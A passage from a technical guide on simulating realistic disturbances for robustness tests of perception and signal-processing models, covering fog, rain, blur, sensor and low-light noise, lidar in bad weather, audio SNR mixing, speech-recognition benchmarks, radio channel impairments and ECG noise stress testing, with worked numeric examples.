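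Fog droplets scatter all visible colours about equally, but simulated fog turns blue if the tester copies the atmospheric light A from a clear blue sky. Mohamed and Huang checked more than 2,000 real daytime fog images and found that the average red, green and blue values were nearly equal. Their simulator uses a neutral grey and keeps its brightness within the range found in those images.

A single value of A describes fog under an evenly bright sky. At night, the light comes from street lamps and headlights, each of which produces a halo in fog. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), a method for changing the weather in driving videos, adds up the light that fog scatters from each lamp. This matters for a requirement that includes dusk, because oncoming headlights in fog can hide a pedestrian who would stay visible under the simple formula.

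### Rain and snow

Raindrops are far larger than fog droplets, up to 10 mm across, and fall at up to 10 m/s. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) simulates near and distant drops differently. Distant drops are too small to see individually, but together they dim the view much as fog does. Near drops leave streaks because they move during the exposure. The tester supplies a photograph, its depth map and a rainfall rate, where 10 mm per hour is moderate and more than 50 mm per hour is heavy.

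The length of a rain streak depends on the camera as well as the weather. In an exposure of 1/100 s, a drop falling at 10 m/s moves 10 cm. If the lens has a focal length equal to 1,000 pixels, the streak is 50 pixels long for a drop 2 m away and 5 pixels long for one 20 m away. In bright light, with an exposure of 1/1,000 s, the nearer drop's streak is 5 pixels long. An overlay of ready-made streaks can reproduce this only if the tester chooses streaks to match the exposure.

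*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) uses a particle simulator to compute the path of every raindrop larger than 1 mm. For each path, it takes the best match from a database of 20 streaks, each in ten variants, and warps it to fit. Tracing the light through every drop would be more exact, but it is slow and requires knowing the shape and material of everything in the scene, which a photograph doesn't provide.

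*RAW-Adapter* uses overlays instead. For rain, it adds prepared layers of streaks to the image. For snow, it uses

y = x·(1 − z) + z·S

where x is the original brightness, z marks the pixels that flakes cover and S is the brightness of the flakes. For heavy rain, it adds the streaks first and then applies the fog formula to the result. This order dims a streak 2 m from the camera as if it were as far away as the building behind it. The overlays also leave the road dry and bare, so the test omits the glare of headlights on wet asphalt and the lane markings that lie under snow.

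### Blur, drops and glare at the lens

A sharp lens focuses a point of light onto a very small spot. Defocus spreads it into a disc, and movement during the exposure draws it into a line. The point-spread function h describes this shape, and convolution applies it to every point of the image:

y(p) = Σ h(q)·x(p − q)

Here p is a pixel's position and q runs over the positions in the shape. The values of h sum to 1, so blur spreads light without adding any. If a row of pixels across the edge of a coat has brightness 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, a horizontal motion blur of three pixels changes it to 0, 0, 33, 67, 100, 100, which makes the edge less steep.

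Testers can calculate a realistic blur length from the car's turning rate, the exposure time and the camera's focal length. If a car turns at 20° per second and the exposure lasts 1/50 s, the camera rotates by 0.4°. With a 1,000-pixel focal length, this blurs the image by about 7 pixels, most of the width of a pedestrian who is 10 pixels wide.

Using one blur shape for the whole frame is a reasonable simplification for a small camera rotation. But a walking pedestrian blurs while the wall behind stays sharp, and defocus varies with distance.

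Drops on the lens bend and blur the light in patches. Unlike falling rain, they stay in place from frame to frame, which matters for components that process video or use two cameras. If the tester drew a new random pattern for every frame, the resulting flicker would itself be a perturbation. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, makes some of its perturbations change smoothly over time. Its frost pattern persists from frame to frame but differs between the left and right cameras. It renders other perturbations within the 3D scene, so each camera shows them from the correct angle.

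Glare adds light. *RAW-Adapter* simulates lens flare as

y = x + F + n

where F is one of ten images of flare alone and n is Gaussian noise. The added light reduces contrast around the flare and can turn pixels fully white. Since flare comes from a strong light source, an overlay is plausible only if the scene contains a lamp or the sun in a matching position.

### Sensor noise

Four noise models are common in test suites. The last column shows typical errors for a dark pixel (brightness 20) and a bright pixel (brightness 200). The photon noise errors are calculated assuming one photon per brightness level.

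| Noise | Formula | What it imitates | Typical error, dark / bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | y = x + n, with n from N(0, 10²) | Electronic noise during readout | 10 / 10 |
| Photon (Poisson) | y from Poisson(x) | Random arrival of light | 4.5 / 14 |
| Speckle | y = x + x·n, with n from N(0, 0.1²) | Interference in laser, radar or ultrasound images | 2 / 20 |
| Salt-and-pepper | y = 0 or 255 with a small probability, otherwise x | Faulty pixels, transmission errors | Mostly 0, sometimes very large |

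Speckle noise only roughly approximates the noise in an ordinary photograph that grows with brightness. Salt-and-pepper noise also imitates faulty pixels imperfectly, because a dead pixel stays in the same place while the simulated specks move in every frame. *RAW-Adapter* simulates a damaged sensor with a separate perturbation that adds black lines and white dots.

Photon noise limits a camera's signal-to-noise ratio, however good its electronics are. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. This ratio is 10 for 100 photons and 100 for 10,000 photons.

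### Why a darkened photograph does not reproduce night

Suppose a daylight pixel collects 10,000 photons, give or take 100. Dividing the image by 100 to simulate low light gives 100, give or take 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 100. A real exposure that collects 100 photons varies by 10. The darkened photograph therefore has only a tenth of the noise it should have, and a detector that passes a test on it may still fail on a real low-light image.

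Readout noise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio most in very dark areas. *Image Formation Concepts*, documentation for the camera simulation library pyBSM, lists readout noise of 1.0 to 3.7 electrons for one Sony sensor. The variances of readout noise and photon noise add, so if each photon releases one electron, a pixel with 10 photons and readout noise of 3.7 electrons has a total noise of √(10 + 3.7²), or 4.9 electrons. Its signal-to-noise ratio is about 2, compared with 3.2 for photon noise alone.

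Cameras also amplify dark images, which brightens the noise along with the signal. A night frame can therefore be about as bright as a day frame but much noisier. A tester who only lowers the brightness may be simulating an effect that the camera partly corrects, while leaving out the added noise.

A better method, which *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) uses, has three steps. The program estimates the raw image by undoing the ISP's processing, darkens it and adds noise there, and then runs the ISP steps again. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) approximates photon and readout noise together as Gaussian noise with variance

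σ² = λ_r + λ_s·y

where y is the darkened signal, λ_r the readout noise and λ_s the strength of the photon noise.

The ISP changes the noise, and adding noise to the finished picture would miss this effect. Demosaicing estimates colours from neighbouring pixels, so an error in one raw pixel spreads to those around it. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) includes this step to make the noise spatially correlated. This correlation can affect a detector, because averaging nine neighbouring pixels cuts independent noise to a third but reduces blotches several pixels wide much less.

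*RAW-Adapter* darkens its images to between 5% and 40% of the original light. At 5%, the 10,000-photon pixel receives 500 photons and its signal-to-noise ratio falls to about 22. A lit street can be hundreds of times dimmer at night than by day, although a longer exposure makes up for part of the difference. Even with a good noise model, a darkened daylight scene has no lit headlights or windows, and its shadows still come from the sun.

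### Exposure, contrast and compression

Simulated overexposure multiplies each pixel's light value by a factor and caps the result at the sensor's maximum. *RAW-Adapter* uses factors from 3.5 to 5. At a factor of 4, every pixel that had more than a quarter of the maximum light turns white, so a pale coat can merge with a sunlit wall, and darkening the stored image afterwards does not separate them.

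A contrast change moves every pixel towards the average brightness m:

y = m + c·(x − m)

With m = 120 and c = 0.4, a coat of brightness 60 becomes 96 and a road of brightness 100 becomes 112, so the difference shrinks from 40 to 16. The contrast formula has the same form as the fog formula with a constant t, so a uniform haze overlay is little more than a contrast change toward a lighter grey.

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. A faint texture of strength 20 is kept when the step is 10 but rounds to zero when the step is 50. A distant pedestrian may occupy only two or three blocks and consist mostly of such faint detail. Most nominal inputs are already JPEG files, so the tester usually compresses them a second time.

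### Overlays, physics-based rendering and generative models

Overlays are fast and repeatable, and they do not move pedestrians in the image, though the drops or flakes can hide them. However, the added layer does not adapt to the scene. Physics-based rendering uses depth and physical units, so the tester can specify 100 m visibility or 10 mm of rain per hour. The quality of the depth map limits the quality of the result, and the images omit effects that the equations do not model, such as wet roads.

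Generative models learn from photographs what weather and night look like. They can darken the sky, light the street lamps and wet the road at the same time. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* simulates fog with a physical formula but turns day into night with a generative model, CycleGAN-Turbo. The model changes colours and shadows as well as brightness, which scaling pixel values cannot do.

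This method gives the tester less control. It has no setting for the amount of light, so it is hard to say what range of lighting the component has passed. The model may also change the content of the image. If it turns a distant worker into a patch of shadow, the old annotation is wrong. The construction-site dataset keeps the image coordinates unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee that every worker is still visible. A person should therefore check a sample of the annotated boxes, especially the small ones.

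The construction-site pipeline also resizes each photograph to the size the generative model accepts, then restores the original size. This can remove fine detail, so a detector may miss a distant worker because of the resizing rather than the darkness. Testers can measure this effect by resizing the daylight images in the same way without converting them to night.

*AutoWeather4D* combines the approaches. It edits video using estimated geometry and materials, but computes fog from explicit scattering coefficients, so the user can set its density. A physical model is better for a requirement stated in metres of visibility because its setting can be checked against the requirement. Generated images are more useful for finding failures caused by effects that nobody thought to model.

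### Lidar in fog, rain and snow

A lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses and records each echo as a point with a distance and an intensity. Fog weakens the pulse both on the way out and back, so the power returned from an object at distance d falls by a factor of exp(−2αd), where α is the attenuation coefficient, like β for the camera. At 100 m visibility, α is 0.03 per metre, so an object 50 m away returns exp(−3), or about 5%, of the power it would return in clear air.

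The fog also reflects some of the pulse. Panwar and colleagues, like Mohamed and Huang, use simulators that compare the fog's echo with the object's echo for each point. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place but loses intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the simulator moves the point to a nearer position inside the fog, so the scan loses distant points and gains false ones near the sensor.

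*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* found the full physical models too slow to run live on a test car. It uses a shortcut that keeps each point with probability

P = exp(−αd)

and adds random false points near the sensor. In this formula α is a severity setting, not a measured property of fog. If the tester wants the survival of points to fall as fast as the returned power, the exponent has to double, since exp(−2αd) is the square of exp(−αd).

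Even then, random removal doesn't match the effect of fog. Suppose the sensor registers only echoes with a strength of at least 1. In clear air, a pedestrian's dark coat 50 m away returns 5 and a reflective road sign at the same distance returns 100. In fog with 100 m visibility, these fall to 0.25 and 5, so the coat disappears and the sign keeps every point. Random removal with α = 0.03 keeps about 22% of the points on both. If each had 40 points, about nine would remain, and the detector might still find the pedestrian whom the physical model removes. Random removal can therefore make the test too easy for dark objects and too hard for reflective ones.

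Rain requires a different model because a large drop may block only part of the beam. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) fills the space in front of the sensor with random drops whose sizes follow measurements of real rain. It replaces each laser beam with several rays that spread out slightly, as the beam does, then leaves, alters or deletes the point depending on the share of rays that hit a drop. The tester sets the rainfall rate and the number of drops per volume.

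*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that such models make simplifying assumptions, particularly about how rain and snow weaken the signal. It combines physics with machine learning. Mohamed and Huang prefer a physical model for fog, because learned simulators often make large errors in distance and intensity or need training for each setting.

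Lidar tests also imitate faults in the sensor. Beam loss removes whole rows of points. The lidar that Panwar and colleagues simulate has 64 beams spread over 25°, so neighbouring beams are about 35 cm apart at a distance of 50 m. About five of them hit a pedestrian 1.7 m tall, and if half the beams fail, only two or three do. Crosstalk occurs when the sensor registers another laser's pulse as its own echo. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the true echo would put the point 15 m too far away. Testers imitate crosstalk by giving a small share of points a wrong distance. Strong sunlight adds background noise and false points.

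When a component uses both a camera and a lidar, the tester should simulate fog for both sensors at the same visibility, as Mohamed and Huang do. Otherwise the component receives a pair of inputs that no real fog could produce. Panwar and colleagues leave their radar data unchanged because fog droplets barely affect radar waves about 4 mm long.

Their dataset annotates vehicles up to 100 m away and keeps the same bounding boxes at every fog density. At 50 m visibility, a car 90 m away keeps less than 0.5% of its contrast in the camera image and returns about 0.002% of the laser power it would return in clear air. Part of any drop in detection accuracy in dense fog therefore comes from vehicles that neither sensor can pick up.

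### NRTK, a toolkit based on sensor physics

NRTK (2026), an open-source toolkit from the company Kitware, covers several stages of this chain. Its most detailed perturbation, *PybsmPerturber*, uses the pyBSM library to simulate a particular camera in a particular place. The engineer describes the camera with figures that are often on its data sheet. The values below for the Sony IMX455 sensor come from pyBSM's documentation.

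| Setting | Effect on the image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | Wider spacing puts fewer pixels on each object | 3.76 µm |
| Well capacity | Most electrons a pixel can hold before it turns white | 51,000 |
| Readout noise | Grain, most visible in dark areas | 1.0 to 3.7 electrons |
| Dark current | Noise that builds up during long exposures | 0.0022 electrons per second |
| Bit depth | Number of brightness steps | 16 bits |

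The engineer also sets the aperture, focal length, exposure time and vibration, and describes the scene by the camera's height, the distance to the target, the wind and the haze. The ground distance covered by one pixel of the original image links the camera settings to the scene.

pyBSM converts the nominal image into electron counts. It blurs and resamples them with a point-spread function that combines effects such as diffraction, defocus, vibration and air turbulence, and then adds photon noise and Gaussian noise. It returns the image at three stages: before the blur, after the blur and with noise. NRTK returns the perturbed picture together with its annotation boxes. The original has to be better than the camera that the engineer wants to simulate, because the program can only degrade an image.

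A physics-based simulation is realistic only if its settings are. NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* uses readout noise of 500,000 electrons in its "light" example, about ten times what a pixel of the Sony sensor can hold. This value makes the effect visible, but an engineer who copied it would not be simulating that camera realistically.

*PybsmPerturber* can't produce the car maker's fog either, because its only two haze settings have visibilities of 23 km and 5 km. For fog, NRTK has a simpler perturbation that takes a strength factor, a depth map and a sky colour. According to NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, the depth map is uniform unless the engineer supplies one, and the default sky colour is the average colour of the image. With those two defaults, the fog formula becomes exactly the contrast change described above. To simulate 100 m visibility, the engineer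 has to supply real distances and a realistic fog colour.

In a worked example, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, run a vehicle and person detector on one aerial photograph at 30 haze strengths. They compare its outputs with those on the clear image, so the test measures prediction-preservation. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed objects and false alarms, starts at 1.0 and falls almost steadily to zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. Detection fails for small objects before medium ones. RichardWebster and Veenhuis write that near objects remain detectable longer because a depth map places the densest haze at the horizon, but their printed code passes no depth map, so the haze is uniform. The near objects probably lasted longer because they are larger in the picture.

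The second test in the example puts up to 275 water drops on the lens. The score falls less evenly than it does in haze, because a drop over a car lowers it more than one over an empty road. RichardWebster and Veenhuis therefore advise repeating the test with several random arrangements of drops. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) states that the toolkit's perturbations are still being compared with real degraded images, and advises against using the toolkit for certification.

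## How noise is added to audio, radio and medical signals

Microphones pick up traffic, antennas pick up other transmitters, and electrodes pick up muscle activity. Unlike a camera's photon noise, which a simulator can calculate from the amount of light, this noise can't be predicted by a simple formula, so testers often record it and mix it into the nominal input. The main setting is the strength of the noise relative to the signal.

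### Signal-to-noise ratio

The power of a digital signal is the average of its squared samples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the signal's power P_s with the noise's power P_n, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_s / P_n)

To reach a target SNR, the tester multiplies every noise sample n by a gain a and adds it to the nominal input x:

y = x + a·n, with a = √[P_s / (P_n · 10^(SNR/10))]

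Suppose the signal has power 1.0 and the recorded noise has power 0.25. Adding the noise unchanged gives an SNR of 6 dB. For an SNR of 10 dB, the noise power has to be a tenth of the signal power, or 0.1, so the tester multiplies the noise by √(0.1/0.25), or about 0.63. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so a tester who forgets the square root and multiplies by 0.4 gets an SNR of 14 dB.

| SNR | Noise power / signal power | Noise amplitude / signal amplitude |
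|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 dB | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |
| −10 dB | 10 | 3.2 |

The formula treats the nominal input as pure signal, but most recordings already contain noise. If a recording has an SNR of 20 dB and the tester adds noise at a target SNR of 20 dB, the noise power doubles and the true SNR is about 17 dB. At a target of 0 dB, the noise already in the recording makes almost no difference.

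### Where the power is measured

Two tests with the same stated SNR can differ in difficulty because speech contains pauses. A 10-second recording with 5 seconds of speech at power 1.0 and 5 seconds of silence has an average power of 0.5. To reach an SNR of 10 dB, a tester who includes the silence adds noise of power 0.05, while one who measures only the speech adds noise of power 0.1, which is 3 dB stronger. *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* (2018) calls leaving out the silence crucial for this reason.

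Some testers also weight frequencies by how well people hear them. *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions* (2016) applies A-weighting, a filter that imitates the ear's low sensitivity to deep sounds, before calculating the SNR. The filter lowers the measured level of a 100 Hz hum by about 19 dB, so the hum enters the mixture about 19 dB stronger than without weighting. Low-frequency car noise therefore carries more energy than other noises at the same stated SNR.

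Echoes in a room change the level of the speech at the microphone by an amount that is hard to predict. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recognising speech from across a room, therefore calculates the SNR after simulating the room, using only the samples that a standard detector marks as speech.

### Speech and sound

The simplest background noise is white noise, a hiss with equal power at all frequencies. Speech recognisers often cope with it well. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise at 10 dB had little effect on their overall error rate. Recorded noise from streets or cafés is more realistic, but it changes from second to second, so two excerpts at the same SNR may not be equally hard. As a compromise, *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) filters white noise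 to match the average spectrum of 500 spoken sentences and makes its loudness rise and fall as it does in speech. The noise then covers the frequencies of speech without containing any words.

To add reverberation, the echoes of a room, the tester convolves speech with the room's impulse response, which is what a microphone would pick up after a very short click. The tester can record or simulate this response. The formula is the same as for image blur, with the impulse response in place of the blur shape, except that each sound spreads only into later ones. A room's reverberation time is how long its echoes take to fade by 60 dB. If that time is 0.6 s and the echoes fade steadily, those of a loud vowel have fallen by only 20 dB after 0.2 s, when the speaker may have reached a quiet consonant. Speaking louder does not help, because the echoes get louder too.

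Clipping occurs when a sound exceeds the largest value the equipment can record. To simulate it, the tester replaces every sample above a limit c with c and every sample below −c with −c. Adding strong noise can also cause clipping by accident if the mixture exceeds the limit of the file format. *Spoofing detection under noisy conditions* prevents this by scaling down the whole mixture, which leaves the SNR unchanged.

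Codecs compress speech for transmission by discarding detail that listeners hardly notice. A tester can reproduce this loss by encoding and decoding each recording with the real codec at a chosen bit rate. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) tested detectors of fake speech with codecs, noise and reverberation. The detectors' ranking changed with the type of degradation, and under noise it also depended on which codec was applied afterwards.

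Packet loss removes short pieces of the signal. *ECGGuard* (2026), which tests hidden watermarks in heart recordings, sets randomly chosen packets of 32 samples to zero, at loss rates of 10% and 50%. But networks often lose several packets in a row. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) cites Gilbert's model of such bursts, in which a channel switches at random between a good and a bad state. If each packet holds 20 ms of speech and 10% are lost independently, the average gap lasts about 22 ms. If the same 10% are lost in bursts averaging four packets, the average gap lasts 80 ms, long enough to remove a consonant. Setting lost packets to zero is realistic only if the receiver leaves gaps silent, and many receivers extend the previous sound instead.

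### Speech-recognition benchmarks

Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. If a person says "stop the car" and the transcript reads "stop the car and thank you for watching", the transcript has five inserted words and the error rate is 5/3, or 167%.

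*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) contains 114 perturbations, including recorded noise, echoes, filters and changes of speed. Its main score is the rise in word error over clean speech, divided by an estimate of how much the perturbation lowers sound quality. Canary-1b, which led a popular leaderboard at the time, ranked fifth. On clean English speech it had a word error rate of 6.0%, compared with 8.0% for Whisper large-v2, but its score for echoes and room acoustics was 15.3, compared with 4.5 for Whisper (lower is better). The benchmark's recorded noise is fairly mild, with SNRs from 10 to 40 dB.

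FFASR tests speech recognition at signal-to-noise ratios down to −2 dB. Saini and colleagues recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber and kept 889 recordings. They placed these voices in 14 simulated furnished rooms with up to two noise sources, each convolved with its own room response. The same people speak in every condition, and the test audio is kept private so that developers cannot train on it. The table gives word error rates for the 15 leading systems.

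| Condition | Mean | Best system | Worst system | Mean, moving talker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% | 43.5% |

Systems that differ by less than two percentage points on clean speech are almost 30 points apart in the noisiest rooms. Saini and colleagues designed each condition to vary one acoustic factor, but moving from the close microphone to the room adds both echo and noise, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The noisiest clips may also contain more echo, because all talkers speak at the same level and a distant talker's voice is fainter at the microphone, which makes the clip more likely to fall into the low-SNR group.

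The smallest Whisper models, which are not among the 15, had error rates of 117% and 137% in the noisiest rooms because they invented sentences during stretches with little speech. Such errors can also make the error rate fall again as noise increases. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), the smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 60% on clean Javanese speech, 149% at −10 dB and 122% at −20 dB, probably because it inserted fewer words at the highest noise level. An empty transcript has an error rate of 100%, so a system that outputs nothing can score better than one that transcribes some words correctly but invents many more.

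The measured effect of reverberation also depends on whether errors are counted by word or by character. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), reverberation raised word error by 15.5 points for the smallest Whisper model and by 2.3 for the largest. Character error rose least for the medium model, by 0.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the largest. The largest model's word error on clean speech was 29%, but its character error was only 3%, which suggests that the scoring counted formatting differences as wrong words.

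### Radio and radar

A radio receiver turns the incoming wave into pairs of numbers that describe its strength and phase. A modulation classifier uses them to identify how the transmitter encodes its data. Testers can simulate the path between transmitter and receiver as

y[k] = e^(j2πfk) · Σ h[m]·x[k − m] + w[k] + g·u[k]

where x is the transmitted signal, k counts the samples and the other terms represent the impairments.

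Thermal noise, w, comes from the random motion of electrons. Testers draw it from a Gaussian distribution. Its power is proportional to bandwidth, so a receiver that admits twice the bandwidth it needs loses 3 dB of SNR.

Fading, described by h, occurs when copies of the signal arrive by different paths and reinforce or cancel each other. Rayleigh fading has no dominant path, while Rician fading includes a strong direct one.

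Frequency offset, f, arises because the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators never match exactly. An offset of 0.01 cycles per sample rotates the signal's phase by 1.28 turns over 128 samples.

Interference, u, is another transmitter's signal. The tester scales it by the gain g, like recorded noise, but it has its own modulation, which the classifier may identify instead of the target signal's.

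According to the survey *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (2026), most research considers only Gaussian noise, although real channels also have bursts of noise and strong echoes, which the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) alone does not capture. *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier with Gaussian noise only. At an SNR of 20 dB, its accuracy was 87.4% with Gaussian noise but 80.0% with Rayleigh fading. Training on all three of the paper's channel types raised accuracy with Rayleigh fading to 85.6%.

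In *Deep Meets Classical*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a neural network applied to raw samples, a set of decision trees applied to signal statistics, and a combination of the two. They trained all three without the impairments below, then measured accuracy across 11 modulation types.

| Added impairment | Network | Trees | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 49.6% | 55.9% |
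| Sampling rate 1% too high | 45.0% | 46.0% | 48.2% |
| Fading with one echo | 40.9% | 46.9% | 47.0% |
| Noise 6 dB below the signal | 44.8% | 39.8% | 46.4% |
| Noise 3 dB below the signal | 35.1% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Frequency offset 0.005 per sample | 36.4% | 31.2% | 35.1% |
| Frequency offset 0.01 per sample | 31.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

The network loses almost 12 points under fading, while the trees lose less than 3. At the smaller frequency offset, the combination does worse than the network alone, probably because it learned from signals without an offset how much to rely on each part.

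Interpreting small differences in such tables requires a control run. *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility for Primary-Preserving Cognitive Decision Correction in Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) reran a finished classifier on its nominal inputs before adding offsets and fading. Differences in computation changed the accuracy from 77.77% in the original run to 77.90%, so the study compared the perturbed results with the new run.

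### Reading the minimum operating ratio

Yin and colleagues' average accuracies are low partly because their dataset has equal numbers of signals at 20 SNR levels, from −20 to +18 dB. Below about −10 dB, every method's accuracy is close to the roughly 9% expected from guessing among 11 classes. The same classifier would have a much higher average on a dataset that began at 0 dB, so engineers plot accuracy against SNR. The combined classifier averages 34% up to 0 dB, roughly 80% at 2 and 4 dB, and 83.5% from 6 dB upwards.

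The minimum operating ratio is the lowest SNR at which accuracy meets the requirement and still meets it at all higher levels tested. Suppose the requirement is 80%, and a classifier scores 74% at 0 dB, 82% at 2 dB and more above that. Linear interpolation gives a minimum of 1.5 dB, but a cautious engineer would report 2 dB, the lowest tested level that passed. There is no minimum if the classifier cannot meet the requirement at any SNR. For example, the combined classifier would probably never reach 95%, because it still confuses two pairs of similar modulation types at +18 dB.

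Random error in the measured accuracy also shifts the crossing point. *Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition With a Reconstruction-Driven Vision Transformer Under Limited Labels* (2025) reports accuracy above 70% beyond 5 dB, using 700 test signals per level. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. If the accuracy curve rises by 4 percentage points per dB, an error of that size moves the crossing point by about 0.4 dB.

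Fitting a curve to all the points reduces this error if the data cover both sides of the crossing. *Lightweight CFR-Based Modulation Adaptation in a Real-Time MIMO-OFDM SDR Testbed* (2026) measured how often blocks of data arrived with errors over a real radio link. It fitted an S-shaped curve for each modulation type and used the SNR at which 10% of blocks failed as the threshold. For QPSK, a simple and robust modulation, only 0.1% of the measurements fell below the threshold, so very few observations of a failing link support that estimate.

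In radar, engineers can convert the signal-to-noise ratio into distance. The power of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance to the target, so doubling the distance weakens the echo by 12 dB. A classifier that tolerates 3 dB more noise therefore extends the range by only about 19%.

### The MIT-BIH noise stress test

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. In 1984, Moody, Muldrow and Mark published a test that adds real noise to clean ECGs. The *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, in PhysioNet's online archive of medical recordings, holds three half-hour noise recordings from active volunteers, with electrodes placed on their limbs where the heartbeat did not show. One recording contains mainly baseline wander, a slow drift caused by movement of the person or the wires. Another contains muscle noise, and the third contains electrode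 motion, the jumps that occur when something pushes or pulls an electrode.

The database also has 12 test recordings, which mix electrode-motion noise into two clean ECGs at signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. Each starts with five clean minutes in which the analyser can adapt. Two noisy minutes then alternate with two clean ones, so the tester can also see how quickly the analyser recovers. The heartbeat annotations come from the clean ECGs, so they remain correct even where noise makes the trace unreadable. A beat missed there is not necessarily the analyser's failure.

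Average power is a poor measure of an ECG's strength because it rises with heart rate, although more frequent beats are no easier to see. The mixing program documented in PhysioNet's *nst* instead measures the peak-to-peak height A of the QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat, and takes the signal power as A²/8, the power of a sine wave of the same height. For the noise, the program subtracts the average of each one-second piece before measuring power, so slow drift, known as baseline wander, adds little to the measured power. Baseline wander therefore enters the mixture at a larger amplitude than the stated SNR suggests.

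A spike of 1 mV gives a signal power of 0.125 mV². Noise with a typical size of 0.2 mV has a power of 0.04 mV². An SNR of −6 dB then requires a noise gain of about 3.5, which raises the typical size of the noise to 0.7 mV.

According to PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing*, most troublesome noise is additive in practice, though some is not. An electrode that falls off, for example, removes the signal. A more serious limit of the ready-made set is that its two clean ECGs cover very little of the variety among patients. Testers can avoid this by mixing the noise into other ECGs.

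Yanık (2026), in *Homeostasis-Inspired, Quality-Adaptive Preprocessing for Multi-Label ECG Diagnosis*, added noise to 2,158 ten-second ECG recordings and tested a small neural network that recognises five diagnostic groups. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with a diagnosis above one without it (0.5 is guessing). Without filtering, the score fell from 0.922 to 0.915 when baseline wander was added at 0 dB. A filter that passes 0.5 to 40 Hz removed nearly all of this loss. With muscle or electrode-motion noise at 0 dB, the score was about 0.90 with or without the filter.

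Losses in practice may be larger than these. Yanık chose the noise for each of the 12 leads independently at random, but the leads share electrodes, so a real jolt disturbs several at once. Independent noise lets a network compensate by comparing leads. The recordings also had only 100 samples per second, which excludes muscle noise above 50 Hz.

The noise recordings are so short that a network trained on them may learn their particular patterns. *DR-net-Mamba* (2026), which removes noise from ECGs, therefore takes its training noise from the first 15 minutes of each recording and its test noise from the rest.

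In tests on brain recordings (EEGs), the measured loss of accuracy also depends on how the tester simulates a failed electrode. In *Beyond Accuracy* (not the satellite study of the same name), Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) added white noise to each channel at −5 dB. The model BrainOmni lost 6.3 points of accuracy, while the other models lost between 11.9 and 20.1. When they instead set each channel to zero with a probability of 50%, BrainOmni lost 12.8 points, more than any other model. It lost only 2.4 points when they removed the same channels from the input, so most of the 12.8-point loss came from the zeros.

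### Why recorded noise can be harder than white noise

White noise spreads its power over all frequencies, including many that the signal does not use. At 360 samples per second, it extends from 0 to 180 Hz. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* gives the range of an ECG in clinical monitoring as 0.05 to 45 Hz. A filter that cuts everything above 45 Hz removes three-quarters of the white noise and improves the SNR by 6 dB. Noise of equal power below 45 Hz passes through, and a filter that blocked it would also damage the heartbeat signal.

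The shape of the noise also affects which errors it causes. White noise rarely resembles a heartbeat on an ECG trace, but the artefact from a jolted electrode can look like an ectopic beat, an extra beat that starts outside the heart's normal pacemaker. The analyser may then report an abnormal rhythm in a healthy patient. Similarly, a speech recogniser may transcribe words from a background conversation as if the intended speaker had said them.

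Noise that a component can easily separate from the signal does less harm, even if it is realistic. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* tested networks that read ECGs converted into images. Baseline wander lowered their F1 scores by less than 0.04, while electrode motion lowered them by about 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the type of image. In *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), baseline wander had almost no effect on the classifier at any SNR down to 6 dB, but white Gaussian noise at 6 dB reduced accuracy, mainly for abnormal beats. Baseline wander is a slow drift that moves the whole heartbeat up or down and leaves its shape nearly intact, whereas white noise obscures the small details that distinguish one type of beat from another.

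## How strong a disturbance the component must tolerate

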